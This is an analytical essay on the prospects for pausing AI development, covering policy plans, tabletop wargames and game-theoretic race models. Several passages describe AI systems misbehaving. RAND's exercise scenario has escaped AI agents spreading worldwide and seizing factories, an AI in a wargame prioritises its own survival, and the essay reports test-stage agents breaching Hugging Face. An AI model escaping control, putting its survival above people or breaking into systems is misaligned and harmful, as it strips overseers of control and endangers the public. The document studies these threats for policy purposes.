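| Plan A | Which plan the president picks, whether China cheats, whether regulators approve a dangerous model | Superintelligence is near, and America chooses well |
| MIRI's four trajectories | Whether governments halt AI, race, do little or threaten sabotage | Advanced AI could be catastrophic |
| MIRI's draft agreement | When it would be safe to resume | Governments are willing to stop |
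| Centre for Future Generations' scenarios | How policymakers respond in each future | A different course for technology and power in each scenario |

### Would governments want it?

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan assumes political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view by 2028. Leaders would have to believe that AI matters, that superintelligence is close, and that American AI policy has to involve China. The reader thought many politicians would treat AI and China as separate subjects.

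The authors largely accept that the necessary political will is unlikely. *Additional Research for Plan A* drew the same objection, and the reply was that such a plan "probably won't happen". Kokotajlo argues that political limits can change quickly, pointing to the Trump administration, which had opposed AI regulation and then used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market. That is evidence that a government can change course quickly, but not that it can sustain the change, since the order lasted less than three weeks and Plan A would restrict every leading developer for more than a decade. Trump's November speech in Shenzhen makes adoption under his presidency look even less likely.

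China might also refuse. Zvi reported a critic's view that China could accept equality with the United States in AI, but not a deal that locked in American superiority. Among Plan A's supporters, Astral Codex Ten called the likely outcome an enforced tie, which would suit China because it is behind, while Kokotajlo stressed that the United States would keep its lead in computing power. Both can be true, because the two countries would face the same limit on model capability but the United States would have more chips to run its models on. China's leaders would still have to decide whether that counted as equality.

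Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously and expect to win in the long run, in which case they would have little reason to sign. They might reconsider if they saw more incidents like the Hugging Face breach, or concluded that the shortage of chips would keep them behind.

After publication, Kokotajlo changed his mind about what the United States should do first. Richard Ngo, who had helped critique drafts of the plan, argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than the race with China. Kokotajlo largely agreed, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. Regulating first would make the offer more credible and start to reduce the danger before any treaty was ready.

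He tentatively suggested requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and no more than 20% for research and training. He thought research and training now take perhaps half, so the limit would cut their share by 60%, and he guessed that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. He expected China to gain only a little ground, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by copying American ones. If he is right, a unilateral American slowdown would shorten the lead over China by fewer months than it delays American progress.

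In his survey of reactions, Zvi found that many opponents of Plan A do not expect superintelligence soon, and he agreed that the plan would be a serious mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Support for the plan therefore depends on timeline forecasts as well as on trust in governments.

### Why not take over the companies?

The same reader asked why no president in the scenario nationalises the AI companies. If voters feared AI and disliked the companies, a candidate could promise a takeover, which is simpler to explain than a verified slowdown. The reader thought the Defense Production Act could provide the legal authority, and doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands.

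The authors may prefer separate companies because of their broad-diffusion principle. Kokotajlo fears that a president with exclusive control of the best AI could become a dictator, and he told 80,000 Hours that having several companies at the same level is a safeguard. That explains why the authors would not recommend nationalisation, but not why a president would resist it. MIRI's national-project trajectory comes closer to covering the case where a president does nationalise AI development.

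Nationalisation would give a forecaster one decision to model instead of several companies' decisions. A government that owned all the companies could stop their training with a single order, and no rival would gain customers from the pause. But if that government chose to race, no American company could hold back on its own.

### Limiting algorithms or chips

Plan A lets computing power grow while regulators restrict improvements in algorithms, the methods that determine how much AI a company gets from each chip. The researcher Tom Davidson calls the growing stock of chips "dry tinder", because companies could use all of it at once if the deal failed. He would instead restrict chips and let algorithms improve, because companies that broke such a deal would still need years to build data centres.

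The plan to destroy new data centres is supposed to remove that danger, but a government might not carry it out. If the United States destroyed Chinese chips, China would destroy American ones, and both economies would suffer. A country could cheat, hoping its rival would tolerate this rather than wreck its own economy. Kokotajlo accepted that this could happen, but replied that a rival would tolerate the cheating only if it thought disaster fairly unlikely, and that several slower years would still have left everyone better prepared.

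He gave three other reasons for allowing more chips. Governments can reverse a build-up of chips by destroying data centres, but they can't reverse the discovery of an algorithm. Existing safety methods are also more likely to fail on a new kind of AI than on extra copies of a familiar one. And the safest methods may need ten times as much computing power. He still called Davidson's version "a very reasonable alternative plan", and *Additional Research for Plan A* noted that limits on chips would be easier to enforce.

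Davidson's approach would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips, whereas regulators might struggle to tell a harmless software improvement from a dangerous one. Published research would make the problem worse, since a secret project could use every discovery. The authors hope to limit this by having companies improve their models mainly with more computing power, which a secret project could not copy.

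Either version would fail if powerful AI came to need very little hardware. One reader of the AI Futures Project blog expected new kinds of computer to run today's best models on about 20 watts and to begin spreading between 2030 and 2035. But Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* noted that the largest training run spread across separate locations had so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. Training a leading model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Regulators can therefore ignore personal devices for now, which weakens the objection that Plan A would require governments to monitor everyone's computer.

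### A longer halt

MIRI and many people who are pessimistic about alignment would rather stop AI development altogether. If there were no new models to approve, regulators could not approve one by mistake, which is the failure Plan A treats as most worrying. Some supporters of a halt would also dismantle the factories and machines that make advanced chips, so that companies could not restart quickly if the agreement failed.

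Plan A's main objection to a halt is that it would not last. Astral Codex Ten compared a halt with arms control. The START treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades but expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted just over two years. While a halt lasted, a secret project would have more time to succeed, and better chips would make cheating easier. Under Plan A, the official projects would keep advancing and could stay ahead of a hidden one. Countries would also share the economic benefits, which would give them a reason to stay in the deal.

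The disagreement depends largely on how long an agreement could hold. If the team's 50% chance of failure is spread evenly over the eleven years from 2029 to 2040, the annual chance of failure is 1 − 0.5^(1/11), or about 6%. At that rate, an agreement would have about a 21% chance of lasting 25 years and a 4% chance of lasting 50. If the annual chance were 1%, those figures would be about 78% and 61%. Kokotajlo said that evidence that countries could keep a stable deal for decades would be a strong argument for something closer to a shutdown.

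## Exercises in which people play the decision-makers

In a tabletop exercise, participants act as decision-makers facing a scripted situation. Unlike someone writing a scenario alone, a player who wants to pause AI development has to persuade other players, who may have good reasons to refuse.

The organisers give each player or team a role and some information. In each turn the players talk, negotiate and choose a move, such as signing a treaty or spending more on safety research. A facilitator can then decide what the moves lead to, using judgement, rules and dice. Or the organisers can write the next turn beforehand, in which case the players' moves do not affect it. The evidence is the record that notetakers or facilitators keep of what people chose and how they argued for it.

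| Exercise | Whom the players represent | Time between turns | What settles the results | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Two governments and two technology companies | About two years | A facilitator, with rules and dice | 43 in the 2024 study |
| RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises | Members of a US National Security Council committee | One week in the Robot Insurgency scenario | A script written in advance | 20 in three published series |
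| AI Futures Project's wargames | The US President, an AI system and others with influence over AI | A few months | A facilitator, with dice for the AI's values | Roughly 25 before *AI 2027* |

### Intelligence Rising

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reported on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, which represented the American and Chinese governments and two companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. The teams compete to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, and it can keep either decision secret. All the teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done. When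 a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

The study does not count outcomes game by game, so it gives most frequencies in words such as "often" and "few", which a forecaster cannot turn into percentages. The facilitators had filled in a form after only 17 of the games, describing the main events and ranking how strongly eleven themes had featured. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator their own forms as a reminder. Each facilitator then listed recurring patterns separately, and the three sorted their lists into groups together.

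When research was public, the companies almost always raced. In most games governments competed through their companies, and in a large minority they competed directly, usually after taking some control of a company. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and cheating was common in those.

To test such agreements, the facilitator could secretly ask each team, after the treaty was signed, whether it would comply or try to cheat. The more effort the teams had put into verification, the harder it was to cheat. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity tried anyway.

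No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of safety concerns, even though the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost all the games and many players already knew about the dangers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that the game often ended better when players paused earlier, before anyone had built such a system, though they thought these early pauses were perhaps less realistic.

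Timing may explain the difference. A team that pauses early gives up part of its lead but has several turns left in which to benefit. By the last turn, more than one team is often ready to deploy, and a team that waits has no later turn in which to benefit. The complete absence of delays could therefore result partly from the game having an end.

Development also slowed in some games without anyone agreeing to it, which a forecaster who looks only for treaties and voluntary pauses would miss. In around a third of the most recent games, competition over chips was the main reason for China to act against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Losing those chips slowed American companies but did not stop them, and it left the two countries less stable and more suspicious of each other. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to prevent deployment.

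### RAND's committee exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, designs its exercises to last two hours and need no preparation. Ten to sixteen people act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the President on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, and described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's undated page *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

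*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one such exercise, which was run four times starting in spring 2025.

1. An expert briefs the committee on a huge cyberattack. It has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.
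2. The players question the expert. The facilitator then takes them through their aims, their options and the likely consequences. The options include military action against a suspected state and shutting down digital systems.
3. The players argue about who did it, because the best responses exclude one another. If China attacked, they want to move quickly to deter it near Taiwan. If an AI system is acting alone, they need China's help to lock down networks. They look for steps that make sense either way, such as isolating suspect data centres.
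4. The second turn takes place a week later. The expert reports that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. Nobody knows what they want.
5. The players revise their advice to the President. They want to shut down the infected systems but doubt that the government can. They also want to understand the agents' aims and find a way to communicate with them.
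6. The facilitator asks the players how they now judge their first response. RAND's analysts later compare the notes from all four runs.

Smith and colleagues listed seven issues central to the discussions, and whether developers should stop training new models was not among them. This does not show that the players would have rejected a pause, because the agents had already escaped and stopping training would have come too late to contain them. The exercise provides evidence about how officials might respond to an escaped system, rather than about whether they would keep building new ones.

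Fifty people took part in the four runs. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth run, so analysts made up most of the first three committees.

The Two Moonshots scenario comes closer to the choice between racing and slowing down. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has already reached AGI and asks for the government's support.

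Players often recommended more investment and looser energy rules so that American companies could move faster. Some also suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Players disagreed about China. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Some players therefore considered a slower pace as part of a deal, but the main recommendations that Predd and colleagues summarised do not include a unilateral American pause.

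The players heard the same briefing, so their disagreement came from what they already believed. An important question was whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who thought it would were more willing to take steps that could destabilise relations with China, and wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures to save time. Forecasters predicting a president's decision should therefore find out whether the president's advisers expect such an advantage.

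*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on RAND's largest published series of exercises, which had ten runs and 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI designed. The players debated whether to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The capability they most wanted was better biological surveillance and early warning.

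### The AI Futures Project's wargames

Kokotajlo and colleagues said wargames were one of the sources for *AI 2027*, and according to a secondhand account, they put the number of exercises at roughly 25. There appears to be no published count of how many ended in a slowdown. The closest substitute is Kokotajlo's remark that upheavals and treaties like those in Veld's scenario often happen in the exercises.

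In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler described a run held after the scenario came out. About a dozen people played characters such as the President and his chief of staff, with one of them playing the whole AI safety community. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months, during which AI improved at the pace in *AI 2027*. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The rolls produced an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

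Because of those dice, even a full list of endings would be hard to interpret. Whether the President races ahead or slows down, the game might end well or badly depending on whether the AI's values happen to be good. To learn about the decision, a reader would also need to know what the President chose and what he knew at the time.

Adler also pointed out that a real superintelligence would make better plans than his. Exercises may therefore make a dangerous system look easier to stop than it would be, which could make players more willing to wait before acting.

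The early wargames shaped the *AI 2027* scenario, which now sets the pace of AI progress in the wargames. The two are therefore not independent forecasts, and if both end in a race, some of the agreement comes from their shared assumptions.

### Players, rules and the opening scene

The most obvious weakness of these exercises is the small number of runs. Suppose a proposal has a 30% chance of coming up in any one run. The chance that it never comes up in four runs is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so its absence from four runs is weak evidence that officials would not think of it.

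Intelligence Rising has a larger sample of 43 games, but they were far from independent. The same three people designed the game, ran it, compared notes as they went, and then wrote the study, mostly from memory. If the games had been independent random draws, and each had offered the final choice, the absence of any delay would suggest that fewer than about 7% of teams facing that choice would delay.

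Some of the findings also follow from the rules. The facilitators found that China could nationalise its companies more easily than the United States could, but they had required the American team to pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or lawsuits. They also found that governments reacted too slowly, in a game they had designed so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The rules may be realistic, but these findings partly reflect what the designers already believed.

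Most players were not the officials or executives they represented. Nearly half of the Intelligence Rising games took place in Britain, and the players came mostly from Europe and North America. They tended to portray China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. This portrayal is better evidence of how Western players imagine China's leaders than of what those leaders would do.

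RAND Europe and its partners partly met this objection by recruiting serving officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members. The officials knew how their governments work, but they were still playing people more senior than themselves. Also, the decisions that matter most for a pause will probably come from the US and Chinese governments and a few companies, rather than European cabinets.

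The players in Intelligence Rising knew more about AI than the general public, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, which takes the dangers of AI very seriously. If anything, such people seem likely to pause too readily, yet none of them delayed at the end. This result is more striking than it would be among players who had never thought about the risk.

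But nothing real was at stake in these exercises, and this could push players either way. They may be more willing to race than they would be in life because the game puts no one in danger, and more willing to pause because they won't lose customers, shares or an election.

The designs also leave out the kind of pause that companies made in 2026. Executives made most of those decisions, and they have no seat on RAND's committee. Intelligence Rising does include companies, but each turn covers about two years, so a six-week delay in training would not show up. The AI Futures exercise begins late in its story, after the point at which a company or government might have slowed down more easily. None of the three would probably have produced anything like Anthropic's delay of its next model.

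### What a single author would miss

Smith and colleagues defended exercises as a way to study a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they are related. A lone author can write that the United States "shuts down the infected systems" without explaining how. Players who tried to do that asked which systems, who owned them, and whether a switch existed. They concluded that the government had neither the plan nor the means. Anyone can now check that finding, so it does not depend on how many groups reached it.

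Exercises also reveal misunderstandings between people who think they agree. In RAND's runs, players could all favour a forceful response to an attack until they realised that some meant confronting China and others meant working with it. An author who has already decided who carried out the attack would have no reason to notice this disagreement.

Running many games is also a good way to find rare ideas, but exercises are much better at showing that something could happen than at measuring how often it would. If only 5% of groups would think of a certain move, the chance that it appears at least once in 43 independent games is 1 − 0.95⁴³, or about 89%. The same games would give only a rough estimate of how common the move is.

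### From how often to how likely

Two findings appear in more than one exercise, so they are less likely to result from one exercise's rules. Fear of falling behind was a major reason to continue AI development in both Intelligence Rising and Two Moonshots, as it was for real companies in 2026. Players also had trouble acting when they could not check what others were doing. In Intelligence Rising, weak verification made cheating easier, and in Two Moonshots the committee had to judge claims about AGI that it could not confirm.

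A third pattern is that governments act only after a crisis. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because RAND's scenarios open with a crisis, so officials in them have no chance to act beforehand.

The share of runs that end in a slowdown is at best a conditional forecast. It estimates how often a slowdown would follow if the world reached the opening scene and the real decision-makers resembled the players. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of runs end in a slowdown, but that there is a 30% chance of a slowdown before the opening scene could happen. The overall chance is then

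0.30 + (0.70 × 0.10) = 0.37,

or 37%, nearly four times the share in the exercise. A forecaster who took the 10% at face value would have ignored every earlier opportunity to slow down.

Adding up the results of different scenarios does not help either, because the number of runs of each scenario is unrelated to how likely that crisis is. RAND published ten runs about a pandemic and four about rogue agents because of what it chose to study and when it could gather enough people.

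Organisers could learn more by running two versions of the same exercise that differ in one respect. For example, the United States might lead China by two months in one version and by a year in the other. If players paused more often with the longer lead, the difference would be informative even if both groups were too willing to pause, since that bias would affect both versions. But organisers would need about 80 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in pauses from 20% to 40% of runs, by the usual statistical standard. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends once they have enough runs of a single scenario. RAND could manage a comparison of that size, since its sessions take two hours and it has already completed hundreds of runs.

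## Game-theoretic models of racing and pausing

When players in an exercise choose to race, it is hard to tell whether they thought the danger was small or distrusted their rivals. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can separate these reasons. A model specifies the players, what each can do, and each player's payoff for every outcome, a number representing how much the player values that outcome. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player would gain by changing only their own choice. A game can have several equilibria, and some may be bad for everyone.

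### Two countries that can race or pause

In this invented example, two countries each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause, without knowing what the other will do. Winning is worth 10 and losing 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. If both pause, each gets 5. If either races, a catastrophe occurs with probability *p*, which is worth −10 to both.

A country that races while its rival pauses wins, for a payoff of 10, unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability *p* and a payoff of −10. Its average payoff is therefore 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 10 − 20*p*. The other payoffs follow in the same way.

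| What the two countries do | Average payoff to the first | If *p* is 10% | If *p* is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First races, second pauses | 10 − 20*p* | 8 | 2 |
| Both pause | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both race | 5 − 15*p* | 3.5 | −1 |
| First pauses, second races | −10*p* | −1 | −4 |

If the rival races, racing is better at any *p* below 100%, because the danger exists anyway and pausing also gives up the chance of winning. If the rival pauses, racing is better only when 10 − 20*p* is more than 5, that is, when *p* is below 25%.

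When *p* is below 25%, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, and at *p* = 10% each gets 3.5 instead of the 5 it would get if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause does not help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

Above 25% the countries are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if it is sure that the other will. Both pausing is an equilibrium, but so is both racing, since neither country wants to pause alone. How sure a country has to be depends on the danger. If it thinks its rival will pause with probability *q*, pausing is the better choice when

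*q* ≥ (1 − *p*) / 3*p*.

At *p* = 30%, the country has to be about 78% sure that its rival will pause. At 40% it has to be 50% sure, and at 50% only 33% sure.

Each government acts on its own estimate of the risk, whatever the true risk is, so one government's low estimate can be enough to make both race. Suppose one government puts *p* at 10% and the other at 40%. The first will race regardless of what the other does. The second would have joined a mutual pause, but if it knows what the first believes, it will race too.

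Verification can partly make up for this confidence. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *v*, early enough for the other country to start racing on equal terms. Keeping the agreement is then better than breaking it if *v* is above (1 − 4*p*) / (1 − *p*). At *p* = 10%, inspectors would need to catch about two cheats in three, and at 20% only one in four. Two governments that see little danger could therefore still keep a pause, but they would need much better inspectors than more worried governments would.

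The example assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. If a lone racer created only half as much risk as two, because it had nobody to beat, pausing would be the better choice even against a racing rival once the risk from two racers exceeded 50%.

### Which game are the real players in?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence presents states with a trust dilemma (also called an assurance game). The case for an American race assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions hold, a rival facing defeat has reason to start a war, so racing raises the risk of a conflict between great powers as well as the risk of losing control of AI. They also think racing would undermine liberal democracy.

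*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, compares states' strategies while allowing for the returns they earn along the way, their beliefs about costs, and how soon they expect artificial general intelligence. RAND also published Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). In Root's model, there is room for cooperation once risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, are included. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, has sliders for readers to enter their own estimates of the danger. This is sensible because people who disagree about which game describes the race often disagree about how great the danger is.

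Company leaders have described something like an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Amodei agreed that such a pause would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers are weaker evidence of an assurance game than they seem, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause that bound everyone, and would differ only in wanting to cheat if it could.

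### Cutting corners to finish first

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

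A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

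*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, so more teams and more enmity make it higher. A large *μ* makes it lower, because a team gains little by skimping on safety if skill mostly decides who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues then let teams know their own capability, or everyone's. These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give when *μ* = 2, so that skill can matter twice as much as dropping every precaution:

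| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because a team that learns it is weak cuts corners to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead. In some cases, such as when skill matters little and enmity is low, sharing everyone's capabilities can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

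Teams in this model cannot pause, and each chooses its safety level only once. The payoffs also don't allow a disaster to be worse than losing to a hated rival. The model therefore cannot represent a government that fears extinction more than defeat by such a rival, even though that government is the most likely to want a pause.

### When a moratorium would serve a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. Their preprint, which has not been through peer review, models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. The model has four variables:

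- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and economic resources.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, compares a catastrophe with a safe win, which is worth 1. At *C* = 5, a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
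- Uncertainty, *σ*, determines how reliably the more capable state wins.

Each state either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races, which makes it 85% safe. The 15% risk comes from an interpretation of surveys of AI researchers. Racing also gives a state a boost equal to a lead of 0.15. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Setting the average payoff from pausing equal to the payoff from racing gives two thresholds for each state. With *s* = 0.85, *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*, and *L* for the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, a state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

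*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1,

and pauses even though its rival is racing if

*C* ≥ [*sW* / (1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1.

For two evenly matched states, *L* is 0.5 and the thresholds are as follows.

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
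| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption. If the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states play Trust, an assurance game like the one in the two-country example. Above 8.9, in Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever the other does.

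A large enough lead creates a fourth world, Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. With a lead of 0.2, *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, this happens when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The lead is bigger than the boost from racing, so the frontrunner can pause and still win about 62% of the time. The laggard has little chance of winning unless it races, and a catastrophe in this range of *C* is not bad enough to deter it. An agreement between unequal states may therefore depend on what it offers the weaker one.

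The main result, that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest, follows from letting *C* exceed 1. It usefully corrects the claim that racing is always the rational choice. But the "moratorium" in the equations is closer to a slowdown in which everyone takes all necessary precautions than to a halt, because when both states pause, one of them still wins safely and collects the full prize. A real halt would give neither state superintelligence while it lasted, so a confident frontrunner might like it much less.

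The uncertainty variable, *σ*, is also narrower than its description. Roussel and colleagues present it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one state always wins. A higher *σ* favours pausing because it makes leads and cut corners matter less. That effect is little evidence of how a government would act if it doubted that anyone could win.

They also argue that governments have come to see loss of control as more harmful, citing public letters, polls and the safety institutes that Britain and then other countries began to set up in November 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but it cannot show whether the American and Chinese presidents now put *C* above 1.6. Trump's speech in Shenzhen suggests that he does not.

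### How quickly rivals notice a stop

In both models, the players choose only once. Real companies watch each other and respond, which can make restraint easier. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's progress raises its own profits and lowers its rival's, but also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Only further development is dangerous, so once both have stopped, they can keep earning from what they have built.

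Each firm compares the rate at which further progress would raise its profits with the rate of disaster. If profits would grow at 50% a year and the disaster rate is 30% a year, the firm continues. If the disaster rate is 60%, it would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too.

When each firm sees the other's decision immediately, neither goes past the point where the two rates are equal. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, with nobody left to race, will want to stop too. The firms need no treaty to stop, but they still develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

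The result changes if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and the rival's work could still cause a disaster in the meantime. If the average delay is long enough, it becomes an equilibrium for firms to race until disaster. In one of the paper's numerical examples, disaster comes on average after one period of racing, and stopping first is worthwhile as long as the average delay is under 15 periods. At that limit, the rival would find out before the disaster only about one time in 16. Stopping is still worthwhile because endless racing makes disaster certain and the firms in the example care a great deal about distant profits. If they cared mainly about near-term profits, the delay would have to be much shorter.

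With fast monitoring, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first. Both continue past the point where they should have stopped, by an amount roughly proportional to the monitoring delay.

Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust, so that each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. Two firms that are willing to stop can do so together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster monitoring makes it safer to stop first, but it also means that a firm loses less by ignoring the agreed date and racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped.

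At middling levels of trust, better monitoring can make outcomes worse before it improves them. With the paper's example values and about an 8% chance that the rival is willing to stop, firms can stop together if the average monitoring delay is three periods. If the delay is one period, firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. If it is a quarter of a period, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Trust as low as 8% is enough only because racing is so dangerous in this example. The order of these results matters more than the exact figures.

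### Pacing, and the lag before release

Most of the pauses of 2026 ended within weeks, so a model in which firms stop for good describes them poorly. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) lets each firm choose any speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of full development speed. There is no risk while safety research can handle the most capable AI, and the risk grows as that AI gets further ahead of the research. Pacing means developing at exactly the speed of safety research.

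Which behaviour lasts depends on how dangerous racing is, how much a firm's own progress raises its profits (*α*), and how much its rival's progress lowers them (*β*). The model represents this danger as a single number, the effective hazard, and compares it with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium but lasting pacing is not, because a firm would rather race and accept the danger. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing regardless of what the rival does is not, because even a firm whose rival never slows down would gain by slowing for a while. Between 0.5 and 1, either can be an equilibrium, as in an assurance game. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Even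 this small loss would stop a firm that only maximises profit from slowing down.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. At *g* = 0.9 they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms would keep to the safe speed at much lower levels of danger. They would also give up less, since the safe speed would be close to full speed. In the model *g* never changes, but a real company can raise it. Anthropic tried to do this when it moved engineers to safety work during its November delay.

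Because rivals cannot see an unreleased model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each new model stays hidden for a fixed time before release. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can race in secret for that long, and its rival finds out too late to prevent the lead. If safety research moves at half speed and models stay hidden for six months, the cheating firm gains three months of full-speed progress.

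Pacing fails at any lag when the hazard is low, and can hold at any lag when the hazard is high. At hazards in between, it can hold only if the lag is short enough. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the longest workable lag is about 0.09 of the model's time units at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.35 at a hazard of 0.8, so raising the hazard by a third makes the limit about four times as long. Even when the lag is within the limit, the firms may not pace, because joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

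The paper suggests that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. This is a reason for the first step in Amodei's September proposal, and for concern that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators all the access it promised. An evaluator who sees only some projects would not shorten the lag for the rest.

The paper assumes that hidden models earn no money and create no danger until release, but the agents that recently broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. If hidden models are dangerous, cheating is less attractive. Hidden models can also help build their successors, which would make a secret lead more valuable. The paper's analysis includes neither effect, so the true limit on the lag could be longer or shorter.

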